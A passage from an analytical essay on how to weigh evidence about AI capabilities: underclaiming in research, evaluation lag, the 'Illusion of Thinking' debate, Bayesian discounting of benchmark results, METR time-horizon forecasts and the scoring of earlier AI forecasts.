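De Toffoli and Duede object to the Riemann result on different grounds, arguing that a proof should be something people can grasp and share, and that a mass of machine-checked code doesn't qualify. There is no readable version so far. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made a similar objection in 1979 to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, so the objection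 isn't a goalpost shift in itself. However, it concerns what people understand and isn't evidence against the model's capabilities.

The results are less informative about the model's reliability. Lean rejects an invalid step however many times a model tries it, so a finished proof doesn't show how often the model went wrong along the way. Aaronson notes that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several without one have been retracted. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with checkable code, according to the Xena Project, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a very high rate for open problems, but anyone relying on answers they couldn't check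 would need to know how often the model had been confidently wrong on the rest.

Human help also varied. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, while the single-prompt results are better evidence of what the model can do alone.

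How well these systems perform outside mathematics is the larger unknown. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a program can easily check an answer and a model can practise on millions of problems. A proof checker such as Lean can't verify a medical diagnosis, and a firm may not learn for years whether a piece of legal advice was sound. Finding out how well a model does such work requires testing it on that work, with cases it hasn't seen.

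## Failures mistaken for limits

People can misread a failed test as easily as a passed one. Suppose the model had scored 40% on the accountancy exam instead of 80%. That would be good evidence about one model, with one set of instructions, on one day. Concluding that AI can't do accountancy would require knowing why the model failed, because that claim covers every other model, including ones nobody has built yet.

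### Bowman's four cases

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) collects examples of this mistake from academic papers about language models older than ChatGPT.

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that the best programs on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, were easy to fool. When their algorithm added misleading text to each passage, people weren't fooled, but the best program's score fell by half. Later authors kept citing this as a fact about current systems, although from 2018 researchers built them differently, training a model first on a large amount of general text and only then on the task. Bowman compiled scores for one program from before this change and two from after it.

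| Questions | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Altered, milder set | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Altered, harder set | 39 | 64 | 69 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the error on the harder set fell by about half, from 61 points to 31. XLNet still scored 20 points lower on that set than on the original questions, but the gap for ReasoNet in 2017 had been 42 points. A prize-winning paper of 2020 cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". The newer scores would have supported a milder version of that claim.

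Published analysis also tends to be about old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and half covered only BERT, so the median lag between a model's release and the published analysis was nearly three years. This is understandable, because careful analysis is slow and researchers often want to reproduce a reported effect. But readers end up comparing the newest models' successes with the faults of much older ones, and some conclude that the successes can't be real. On one set of Winograd questions, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a later model, got 96% right. DeBERTa works with nearly the same software, so the researchers who studied only BERT could probably have run their analysis on it as well.

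Other authors took claims about understanding too far. Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument that, on some definitions of "meaning", a model can't learn meaning from text alone, but he points out that the argument can't be used to predict how well a model will do a task that consists entirely of text. Several papers cited it as though it could. One used it to motivate a new training technique, which makes little sense because the argument would apply equally to a model trained on the same text with that technique.

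Bowman also criticises how people interpret tests built from questions that a model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 99% of reading questions correctly. If people keep trying questions on it until they have 1,000 failures, and publish those as a test, the model will score zero and similar models will do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made up of questions on which reasonable people disagree. Tests built from a model's failures can show what kinds of mistake it makes, but not how often it makes them. WinoGrande used a related method to filter out questions that were easy for weak models, which may explain some of the drop in scores from the older Winograd questions.

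### Harms, remedies and motives

One of Bowman's main worries is that researchers who understate what models can do will lose credibility. A company that screens job applications with a language model can see that the model is useful. If researchers tell the company that the model doesn't understand language, it has little reason to listen when they warn that the model is biased against some applicants, even though that may be true. He also argues that governments and researchers will prepare badly for more capable systems if they don't know what current ones can do. Both arguments are plausible, but he gives no example of a company that ignored a warning for this reason, or of preparations that went wrong.

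Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. This rule covers only failures because researchers tend to retest old successes on each new generation of models, but not old failures. He also recommends software that makes it easy to repeat an analysis on a new model, and forecasts of performance that people could check new claims against.

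Bowman thinks researchers often understate results to counter hype, but many of his examples have a more ordinary explanation. Researchers who propose a new method benefit if existing ones look bad, and someone trying to deflate hype would be unlikely to say that AI systems can't do something and then present one that can. In 2021, for example, the developers of Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements, contrasted its accuracy of more than 90% with 52% for GPT-3. That was GPT-3's score without any examples of the task, and it got about 84% after seeing a few. Other authors copy a description of an old result without checking whether it still holds. These things happen in fields without any hype, so telling researchers to worry less about hype probably wouldn't help much, whereas Bowman's rule would help whatever their motives.

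### The lag in 2025 and 2026

The lag has persisted. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to extract data from 18,574 papers that tested language models on practical tasks, nearly all published between 2022 and April 2026. They measured capability on an index that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing. This gap grew by about 4 points a year. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

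The size of the gap is uncertain, because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. In 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points, though authors who report dates may be more careful about which model they choose. The delay between testing and publication adds to this gap. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, not just about the models in the study.

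The same data offer some evidence about motives. If researchers picked weak models to make AI look bad, papers with negative conclusions should test models that are further behind than those in papers with positive conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign of this.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured how old the newest model named in each study was when the study was published. The average age rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Some increase was inevitable, since ChatGPT was only a few months old at the start. But the median age was 21 months in randomised trials, usually the strongest kind of medical evidence, compared with 3 months in preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

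Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame this difference on the choice of model, not the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of the trials had tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, and that trials of current families lagged no more than other studies. Their inference is shaky. Only 22 trials covered current families, and a trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and took two years would count as a study of a discontinued family partly because it was slow. Either way, they sensibly advise designing trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model.

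Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, looked at 40 varied papers from the year to July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each paper was 281 days at publication, and only three papers had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. That median age is much lower than the three years Bowman found, but Iacono chose the papers by hand, so the two samples aren't comparable. Models can also improve quickly. GPT-4o scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5, released fifteen months later, scored 75%, although the test set-ups differed.

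### Failures with other causes

Even a test of the newest model may not show what it can do. Firestone pointed out that babies may drop toys because their hands are clumsy, and advised researchers to compare people and machines under similar constraints. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test of it, when something else may have caused the failure.

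A test may require a skill besides the one researchers want to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank wanted to know whether models could tell "Every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "Every child have studied". They could ask a model which sentence was better, or check which one it gave a higher probability. The second method often produced better results, because the first also requires the model to answer questions about grammar.

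Comparing language models with people is unfair if only the people get help. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

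A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its answer internally over an adjustable number of steps. In one example, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because something is too big. After a few steps the model favoured "jars" as the answer, and with more steps it switched to "glow sticks". A model may instead have a general method that something else disrupts. In Nanda's clock-arithmetic network, memorised answers kept causing mistakes for a while after the general procedure had formed.

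An explanation of this kind can become an excuse for any failure. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" and found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly, so the failure is weak evidence about their ability to draw analogies. But people have to keep track of positions too. Researchers can settle such a dispute by removing the suspected obstacle, here by giving the model a tool that counts, and seeing whether the failure disappears.

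Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a method because it differs from the human one. They add that anyone who defines an ability as requiring the brain's physical construction has already ruled out computers, so no experiment could show that a computer has it.

In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner named a related bias "anthropofabulation". It combines human-centred definitions of mental abilities with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. Critics with this bias compare an animal or a machine with an ideal person who never loses track or is misled by an irrelevant detail. Real people would often make some of the same mistakes.

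### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known recent report of a failure, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that reason step by step before answering, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks. A program checked every move.

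Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size it dropped to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to reason for less time, although they were allowed more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply for which the model Claude Opus did most of the writing, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that the models lacked the space to answer. A tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write down, so the answer needs roughly:

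10 × (2^N − 1) tokens

A solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, while one for thirteen takes about 82,000 and doesn't. Yet the collapse came at around eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,550. The first version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models would rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have put the cutoff at six or seven disks and explained the collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation.

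Lawsen then suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, since one had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. That may happen sometimes. But with eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move.

Small errors also add up over a long answer. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. That gives 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine, which looks like a collapse even though the model is equally good at every move. But this can't fully explain Claude's results. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it had succeeded 97% of the time, the same error rate per move would give 78% at eight disks. Its actual accuracy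 there was close to zero, so it must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles.

Lawsen's strongest objection was that the study had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version, along with towers of more than twelve disks. They noted that models had mostly failed already with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

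Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the experiments later in 2025. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, but they could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. Crossings of that size need a boat that holds at least four, which makes them easy, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. The result is consistent with the failure on three pairs, but it is a good reason not to judge a puzzle's difficulty by the length of its solution.

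Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all of them succeeded, though the number of trials was small. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the solution is so well known that models have probably seen it in training. Writing the program shows that a model knows the procedure, but not that it can carry out the steps itself, as the original test required.

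Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a procedure for the checkers puzzle, to test whether the models' trouble with following one was specific to the Tower of Hanoi. Again they saw no real improvement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checkers procedure was a trial-and-error search that still left the models to find the solution themselves, while the Hanoi procedure determines every move.

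In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Their software supplied the strategy, prompted the model for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers.

The study still shows only that the models of early 2025 made mistakes when they had to write out a long procedure unaided. They did so well before they ran out of space, even when the prompt gave them the procedure. The suggestion of fundamental barriers doesn't follow from this. The study had no human comparison group for its puzzles, and most people would probably make mistakes too if they had to write out 255 moves without touching the disks. Shojaee and colleagues also asked how anyone could expect a model that can't reliably reason through a sequence of steps to write complex code. Programming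 tests can measure coding ability more directly than puzzles can.

### When a failure deserves full weight

Unpredictable mistakes on easy tasks are a problem for anyone who relies on a model to do a whole job correctly, even if the model can also solve hard ones. If an assistant gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

Some failures appear only when people use a system. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes an Oxford study in which chatbots often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions. The journalist Kevin Roose pointed out that the study used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were out of date by the time it appeared. That is a fair reason not to apply its exact figures to newer models. But the models identified a relevant condition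 in about 95% of cases on their own, while people using them did so in at most about a third. An exam score would not have revealed this gap, and a higher exam score for a newer model wouldn't show that the gap had closed.

An old model is also the right one to study if people still use it. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer models generally did better, but that release date did not reliably predict performance. It recommends that hospitals consider staying on one version and testing again before they upgrade. A trial of last year's model may give such a hospital exactly the evidence it needs.

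It could also be unfair to make critics repeat every study on the newest model before anyone listens, because a company could then escape criticism by releasing models faster than academics can test them. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. A developer that thinks it has fixed a reported failure in its new model is usually in the best position to rerun the test and publish the result.

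### A checklist for reading a reported failure

| What to check | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Model date | Which version did the researchers test, when, and how far behind the best available model was it? |
| Elicitation | Did the model get clear instructions, examples and time to reason? |
| Harness | Did it have the tools, memory and space for an answer that it would have in real use? |
| Human comparison | How did real people do on the same task, with the same help? |
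| Newer models | Has anyone repeated the test on a later model, and did the failure shrink? |

Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of papers on models capable of step-by-step reasoning reported whether that mode was on, even in the full text. They also estimate that nine downgrades to a model and its set-up could cut a score on SWE-bench Verified from about 81% to 10%. Most of those steps are rough estimates and several change the model itself, so the drop only illustrates how much the set-up might matter. The harness can also affect the highest scores. Astra came close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 under only one of two set-ups.

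A missing answer matters more for some claims than for others. Iacono suggests that statements about what AI can or can't do go out of date fastest, while findings about people, such as how far students trust a chatbot, may hold for longer. The statement that a particular version of GPT-4o scored 68% on some test in September 2024 will always be true, but "language models score 68%" may be false within months.

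A failure that holds up under every check is strong evidence about the best models of the day but weaker evidence about their successors, because a single test can't show whether the failure is shrinking. For someone forecasting in 2019, the most useful information in Bowman's SQuAD table would have been how the error changed from one model to the next. On the harder set, it halved in two years.

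## How a discount changes a forecast

A forecaster who has settled on an explanation for a test result still has to decide how far the result should move the forecast. Probability theory has a rule for this, which uses odds and a likelihood ratio. The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system has the capability, divided by its probability if the system lacks it. The rule is:

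new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To discount a pass is to bring its likelihood ratio closer to 1, the value at which a result changes nothing.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do a junior accountant's work, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The observer also thinks that a model with the capability would pass a certain exam 90% of the time, and one without it 10% of the time. The model passes:

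likelihood ratio = 0.9/0.1 = 9
new odds = 0.25 × 9 = 2.25
new probability = 2.25/3.25 = 69%

A second observer suspects a leak and thinks that a model without the capability would pass 60% of the time:

likelihood ratio = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5
new odds = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375
new probability = 0.375/1.375 = 27%

They disagree only about the chance of passing without the skill, and they can look for evidence about that. They could give the exam to models that plainly can't do accountancy, or work out how much of the exam would have had to leak for such a model to pass.

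If the model passes more exams, and the results are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by the same ratio again. After three passes, the first observer's odds are 0.25 × 9³ = 182, and the second's are 0.25 × 1.5³ = 0.84.

| Passes | If 10% of models without the capability would pass | If 60% would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 27% |
| 2 | 95% | 36% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 46% |

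The second observer's estimate rises more slowly and exceeds 95% after eleven passes instead of two. An observer who thinks a model without the capability would pass 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1 and will stay at 20% however many such exams the model passes.

### Several passes with one flaw

The figure of 99.5% is too high if the same flaw could explain all three passes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the exams share a flaw, such as questions from one leaked collection, which lets a model without the capability pass all of them. Otherwise, such a model has a 10% chance on each. The chance that it passes all three is:

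0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.1009

A model with the capability passes all three exams with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The likelihood ratio is 0.729/0.1009, or about 7.2, compared with 729 if the exams were independent. The new odds are 0.25 × 7.2 = 1.8, a probability of 64%. The observer is right to discount the passes heavily, even while thinking the flaw unlikely.

The third exam adds nothing in this example, because the probability was already 65% after two. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in *Too good to be true*, using police line-ups. Honest witnesses often fail to pick out a guilty suspect, so a long unanimous run starts to suggest that the line-up is biased towards the suspect. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, and the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt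 to 95%. Gunn and colleagues point out that under ancient Jewish law, a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit him.

A fourth exam without the flaw is far more informative than another one with it. If the model passes an exam written by different people from unpublished material, the usual ratio of 9 applies, and the odds rise from 1.8 to 16.3, or 94%. If it fails, they drop to 0.2, or 17%, which is lower than before any of the exams. Passing even one suspect exam and one clean one would give 91%. Resolving suspected contamination therefore requires a different kind of test, rather than more tests of the same kind or more argument about the old ones.

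Real results are often less independent than they look. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. AI systems had attempted each task several times, and 83% of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* includes a guess that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may be worth about three data points.

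The size of the discount still depends on how likely the flaw is. If its probability is 1% instead of 10%, the observer reaches 94% after three passes, without a fourth exam. A critic who suggests a shared flaw should therefore give a rough probability for it.

### Discounting successes but not failures

Discounting passes on an exam also means discounting failures. If a model with the capability fails 10% of the time, and a model without it passes 60% of the time and so fails 40%, the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Someone who takes the failure at face value uses 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which assumes that a model without the capability fails 90% of the time and contradicts the 60% pass rate.

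Suppose the model takes five independent exams of this kind, passes four and fails one.

| How the observer treats results | Likelihood ratio for all five | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Takes passes and failures at face value | 9⁴ × 1/9 = 729 | 99.5% |
| Discounts both consistently | 1.5⁴ × 1/4 = 1.27 | 24% |
| Discounts only the passes | 1.5⁴ × 1/9 = 0.56 | 12% |

The observer who discounts only the passes became less confident in a model that passed four exams out of five. With these numbers, a model has to pass more than about 84% of its exams to keep that observer's confidence from falling.

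Discounting passes but not failures can be right if they come from different exams. A failure on an exam with fresh questions deserves its full weight even if the passes came from leaked questions. But failures also need a discount when something other than a lack of ability may have caused them. If poor instructions would make even a capable model fail 30% of the time, a failure has a ratio of 0.3/0.9, or 1/3.

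### Starting again from zero

When scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, researchers replace it with a harder one, on which the best models may score 2%. The same models had just scored near the maximum on the old benchmark, so the low score comes from the difficulty of the new questions. Someone who looks only at the new benchmark would conclude that the models can do almost nothing.

Repeatedly replacing benchmarks also breaks up the record that a forecaster would use. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2027 or 2035 if tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. Each benchmark supplies a few years of scores, and 60% on one can't be compared with 10% on the next. Running some older models on the new test and some newer models on the old one partly solves this, because the shared results link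 the two sets of scores.

Near-zero scores distort a forecast most when the forecaster extends them in a straight line. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) expected AI systems of the time to do very badly on any good benchmark of robotics or remote office work. A straight line through such scores might put success decades or even centuries away. Erdil also reprints a 2016 list by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Extrapolating from that list would have missed most of what language models could do nine years later.

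Erdil finds the same mistake in an influential economic estimate by Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu takes the 20% of American work, by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Savings of about 15% on those tasks then raise output by less than 1% over ten years. The arithmetic is reasonable for models slightly better than those of 2024. But the result is proportional to the 20%, so it doubles if models learn to do twice as much of the work. Holding that share fixed for a decade amounts to forecasting that models will gain no new abilities.

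For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, Erdil would base forecasts on how much computing power and training data a human brain needs to learn them, rather than on trends. This avoids assuming that progress follows a straight line, but the result is very uncertain. One of his inputs, the computation needed to discover a learning method as good as the brain's, has a range of at least fifteen powers of ten.

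### Reading percentages as equal steps

A rise from 2% to 4% looks much smaller than one from 10% to 20%. On a logarithmic scale they are the same size, because both are doublings. A logarithmic scale stops working near the top, since no score can double from 60%, so statisticians often use the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

A score's logit rises by 0.71 when the score goes from 2% to 4% and by 0.81 from 10% to 20%, but by only 0.20 from 10% to 12%. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he read such scores on the wrong scale.

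Suppose a model scores 2% on a new benchmark, and its successor scores 4% six months later. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict a score of 50% in 23 more steps, or eleven and a half years. One who expects equal steps in the logit will predict it in about four and a half steps, or two years and three months, because the logit has to rise from −3.18 to 0 and gains 0.71 per step. Both forecasters have the same data and give the same credit for the 4%.

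Straight-line forecasts can also be too optimistic. If scores rise from 40% to 60% in six months, a straight line reaches 100% after another year, while equal steps in the logit reach 88%. In practice, straight-line forecasts tend to be too pessimistic, because people make new benchmarks hard and most therefore start with low scores. Replacing benchmarks often and extrapolating the new scores in a straight line therefore worsen each other's effects.

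### How many months a discount costs

For a capability that grows by doubling, a simple formula shows how far a discount moves a forecast date. The usual example is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and fitted a curve for each system showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

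If the horizon is H now and doubles every T months, it reaches a target G after T × log₂(G/H) months. A critic who thinks the measured horizon is k times too long replaces H with H/k. The forecast becomes:

T × log₂(kG/H) = T × log₂(G/H) + T × log₂(k)

The discount therefore delays the forecast by T × log₂(k) months, however far away the target is. With a discount of k = 4 and the doubling time of T = 3.6 months from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), the delay is 3.6 × 2 = 7.2 months. The table shows the delay for discounts of realistic sizes, both at this doubling time and at one of seven months, which is close to the trend METR had found by early 2025.

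| Reason for the discount | k | Delay if T = 3.6 months | Delay if T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error in measuring a horizon | 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50% | 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| A tenfold overestimate | 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| Moving from software to visual computer use | 40–100 | 19–24 months | 37–47 months |

The first and last values of k come from METR's (2026) note on the measure's limitations, and the factor of five comes from the original paper. METR said in its 2025 summary of that paper that a tenfold error would change arrival dates by only around two years, which agrees with the last column. The figures for computer use also depend on the assumption that AI improves as fast at computer use as at software, which a critic may reasonably doubt.

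The formula also agrees with a more elaborate analysis. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are far too long, because some tasks are much harder than others that take people the same time. Allowing for this spread in difficulty cut the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 21.1 minutes to 0.8, a factor of 26. With that analysis's doubling time of 4.3 months, the formula gives a delay of 20 months. The analysis's full model gave the same delay, moving the date for month-long tasks from February 2029 to October 2030. The discount itself is in dispute, because a statistician who works with METR replied that his own model produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

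These delays matter to someone planning for the next two years, but they are small compared with the discounts that cause them. Someone who thinks a model is ten times less capable than its makers say may feel that the two sides disagree fundamentally, even though their forecasts should differ by about a year.

An error in the doubling time can change a forecast more. A 32-fold rise takes five doublings, which is 18 months if each takes 3.6 months and 35 months if each takes seven. The doubling time does seem steadier than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans moved the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't rule out that METR had timed stronger programmers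 on the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

A discount changes the trend itself if it is larger for newer models. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models, so it flattened the curve slightly. If a critic's discount factor k doubles every year while the true horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the credited horizon doubles only about every five months.

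In the extreme case, k grows as fast as the capability. A critic who explains away each new result as fully as the last will credit the newest model with no more than its predecessors, so the forecast date never gets closer. This can happen without anyone intending it. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. If "human level" means at least 50% success at every task length, it isn't clear that any system will ever qualify, however far it surpasses people.

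### Measuring capability without equal units

One objection to measuring progress in steps and factors is that capability has no units. Nobody has shown that each point on an AI benchmark stands for the same gain in capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* compares scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts and squashes others. A jump of 20 percentage points on a test of 300 mathematics problems could reflect a broad improvement or one new trick that solves 60 similar problems. The post suggests using most scores only to rank models roughly and to record milestones.

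Time horizons are measured in minutes, but equal multiples of them aren't equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty barely changed among tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially but see no reason to assume the same pattern will hold for tasks longer than those METR has used.

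The choice of tasks also matters. In January 2026, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model released in February was measured at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, and that by March she expected more than 100. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, but on a new, harder set of tasks. Whether her first forecast was too low depends on whether an hour on the new tasks equals an hour on the old ones.

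There may be no single scale of AI capability. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a method for evaluating AI, cites one study that found a single general factor behind language models' scores, another that found two and a third that found three. It says the results differ partly because the models under study keep changing.

The objection doesn't affect the calculations with passes and failures, which need a criterion that a system either meets or doesn't, and a probability for each result, but no units of capability. The objection does weaken the case for logits. Equal steps in the logit aren't necessarily equal steps in ability, so the only good reason to prefer logits is that they predict later scores better, which a forecaster has to check for each benchmark.

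The delay formula needs restating, because "four times less capable" has no clear meaning outside the chosen set of tasks. A critic can instead express the discount as a date, by saying that the model that looks like the best available is really no better than the best model of seven months ago. That claim depends only on the order of the models, which doesn't change when parts of the scale are stretched or compressed. Anyone can test it by giving both models new tasks of the kind in question.

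For levels that no model has reached, a forecaster has to assume the shape of the curve, so using dates doesn't remove the problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curve shapes to the same results, and all four fitted about equally well. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, steady exponential growth gave a date of July 2032 and one accelerating curve gave December 2029, while a curve that levels off almost never reached that length.

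## AI forecasts compared with what happened

Since 2021 several groups have collected dated, numerical forecasts about AI and scored them afterwards. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks and in mathematics. Many older predictions, and newer ones about cars and jobs, overestimated the pace of change.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four AI benchmarks on 30 June in each of the next four years. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice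 exam questions from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. The forecasters had given scores this high a very low probability on both benchmarks.

Models improved slightly faster than the forecasters expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat more slowly at identifying images that somebody had altered to fool the models.

Timing exaggerated the miss on MATH, because the Minerva result came out on the day the question closed. Had it come out a day later, the best score on record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked a little too optimistic. But timing can't explain the miss in a second forecast, which Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Its members thought there was only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%,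 the score Minerva reached in 2022.

In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following June, after his research group spent an hour listing likely sources of improvement. He published them with his reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). According to his follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

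Also in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on the risks and others superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields). They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, scored the first 38 questions to resolve and published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

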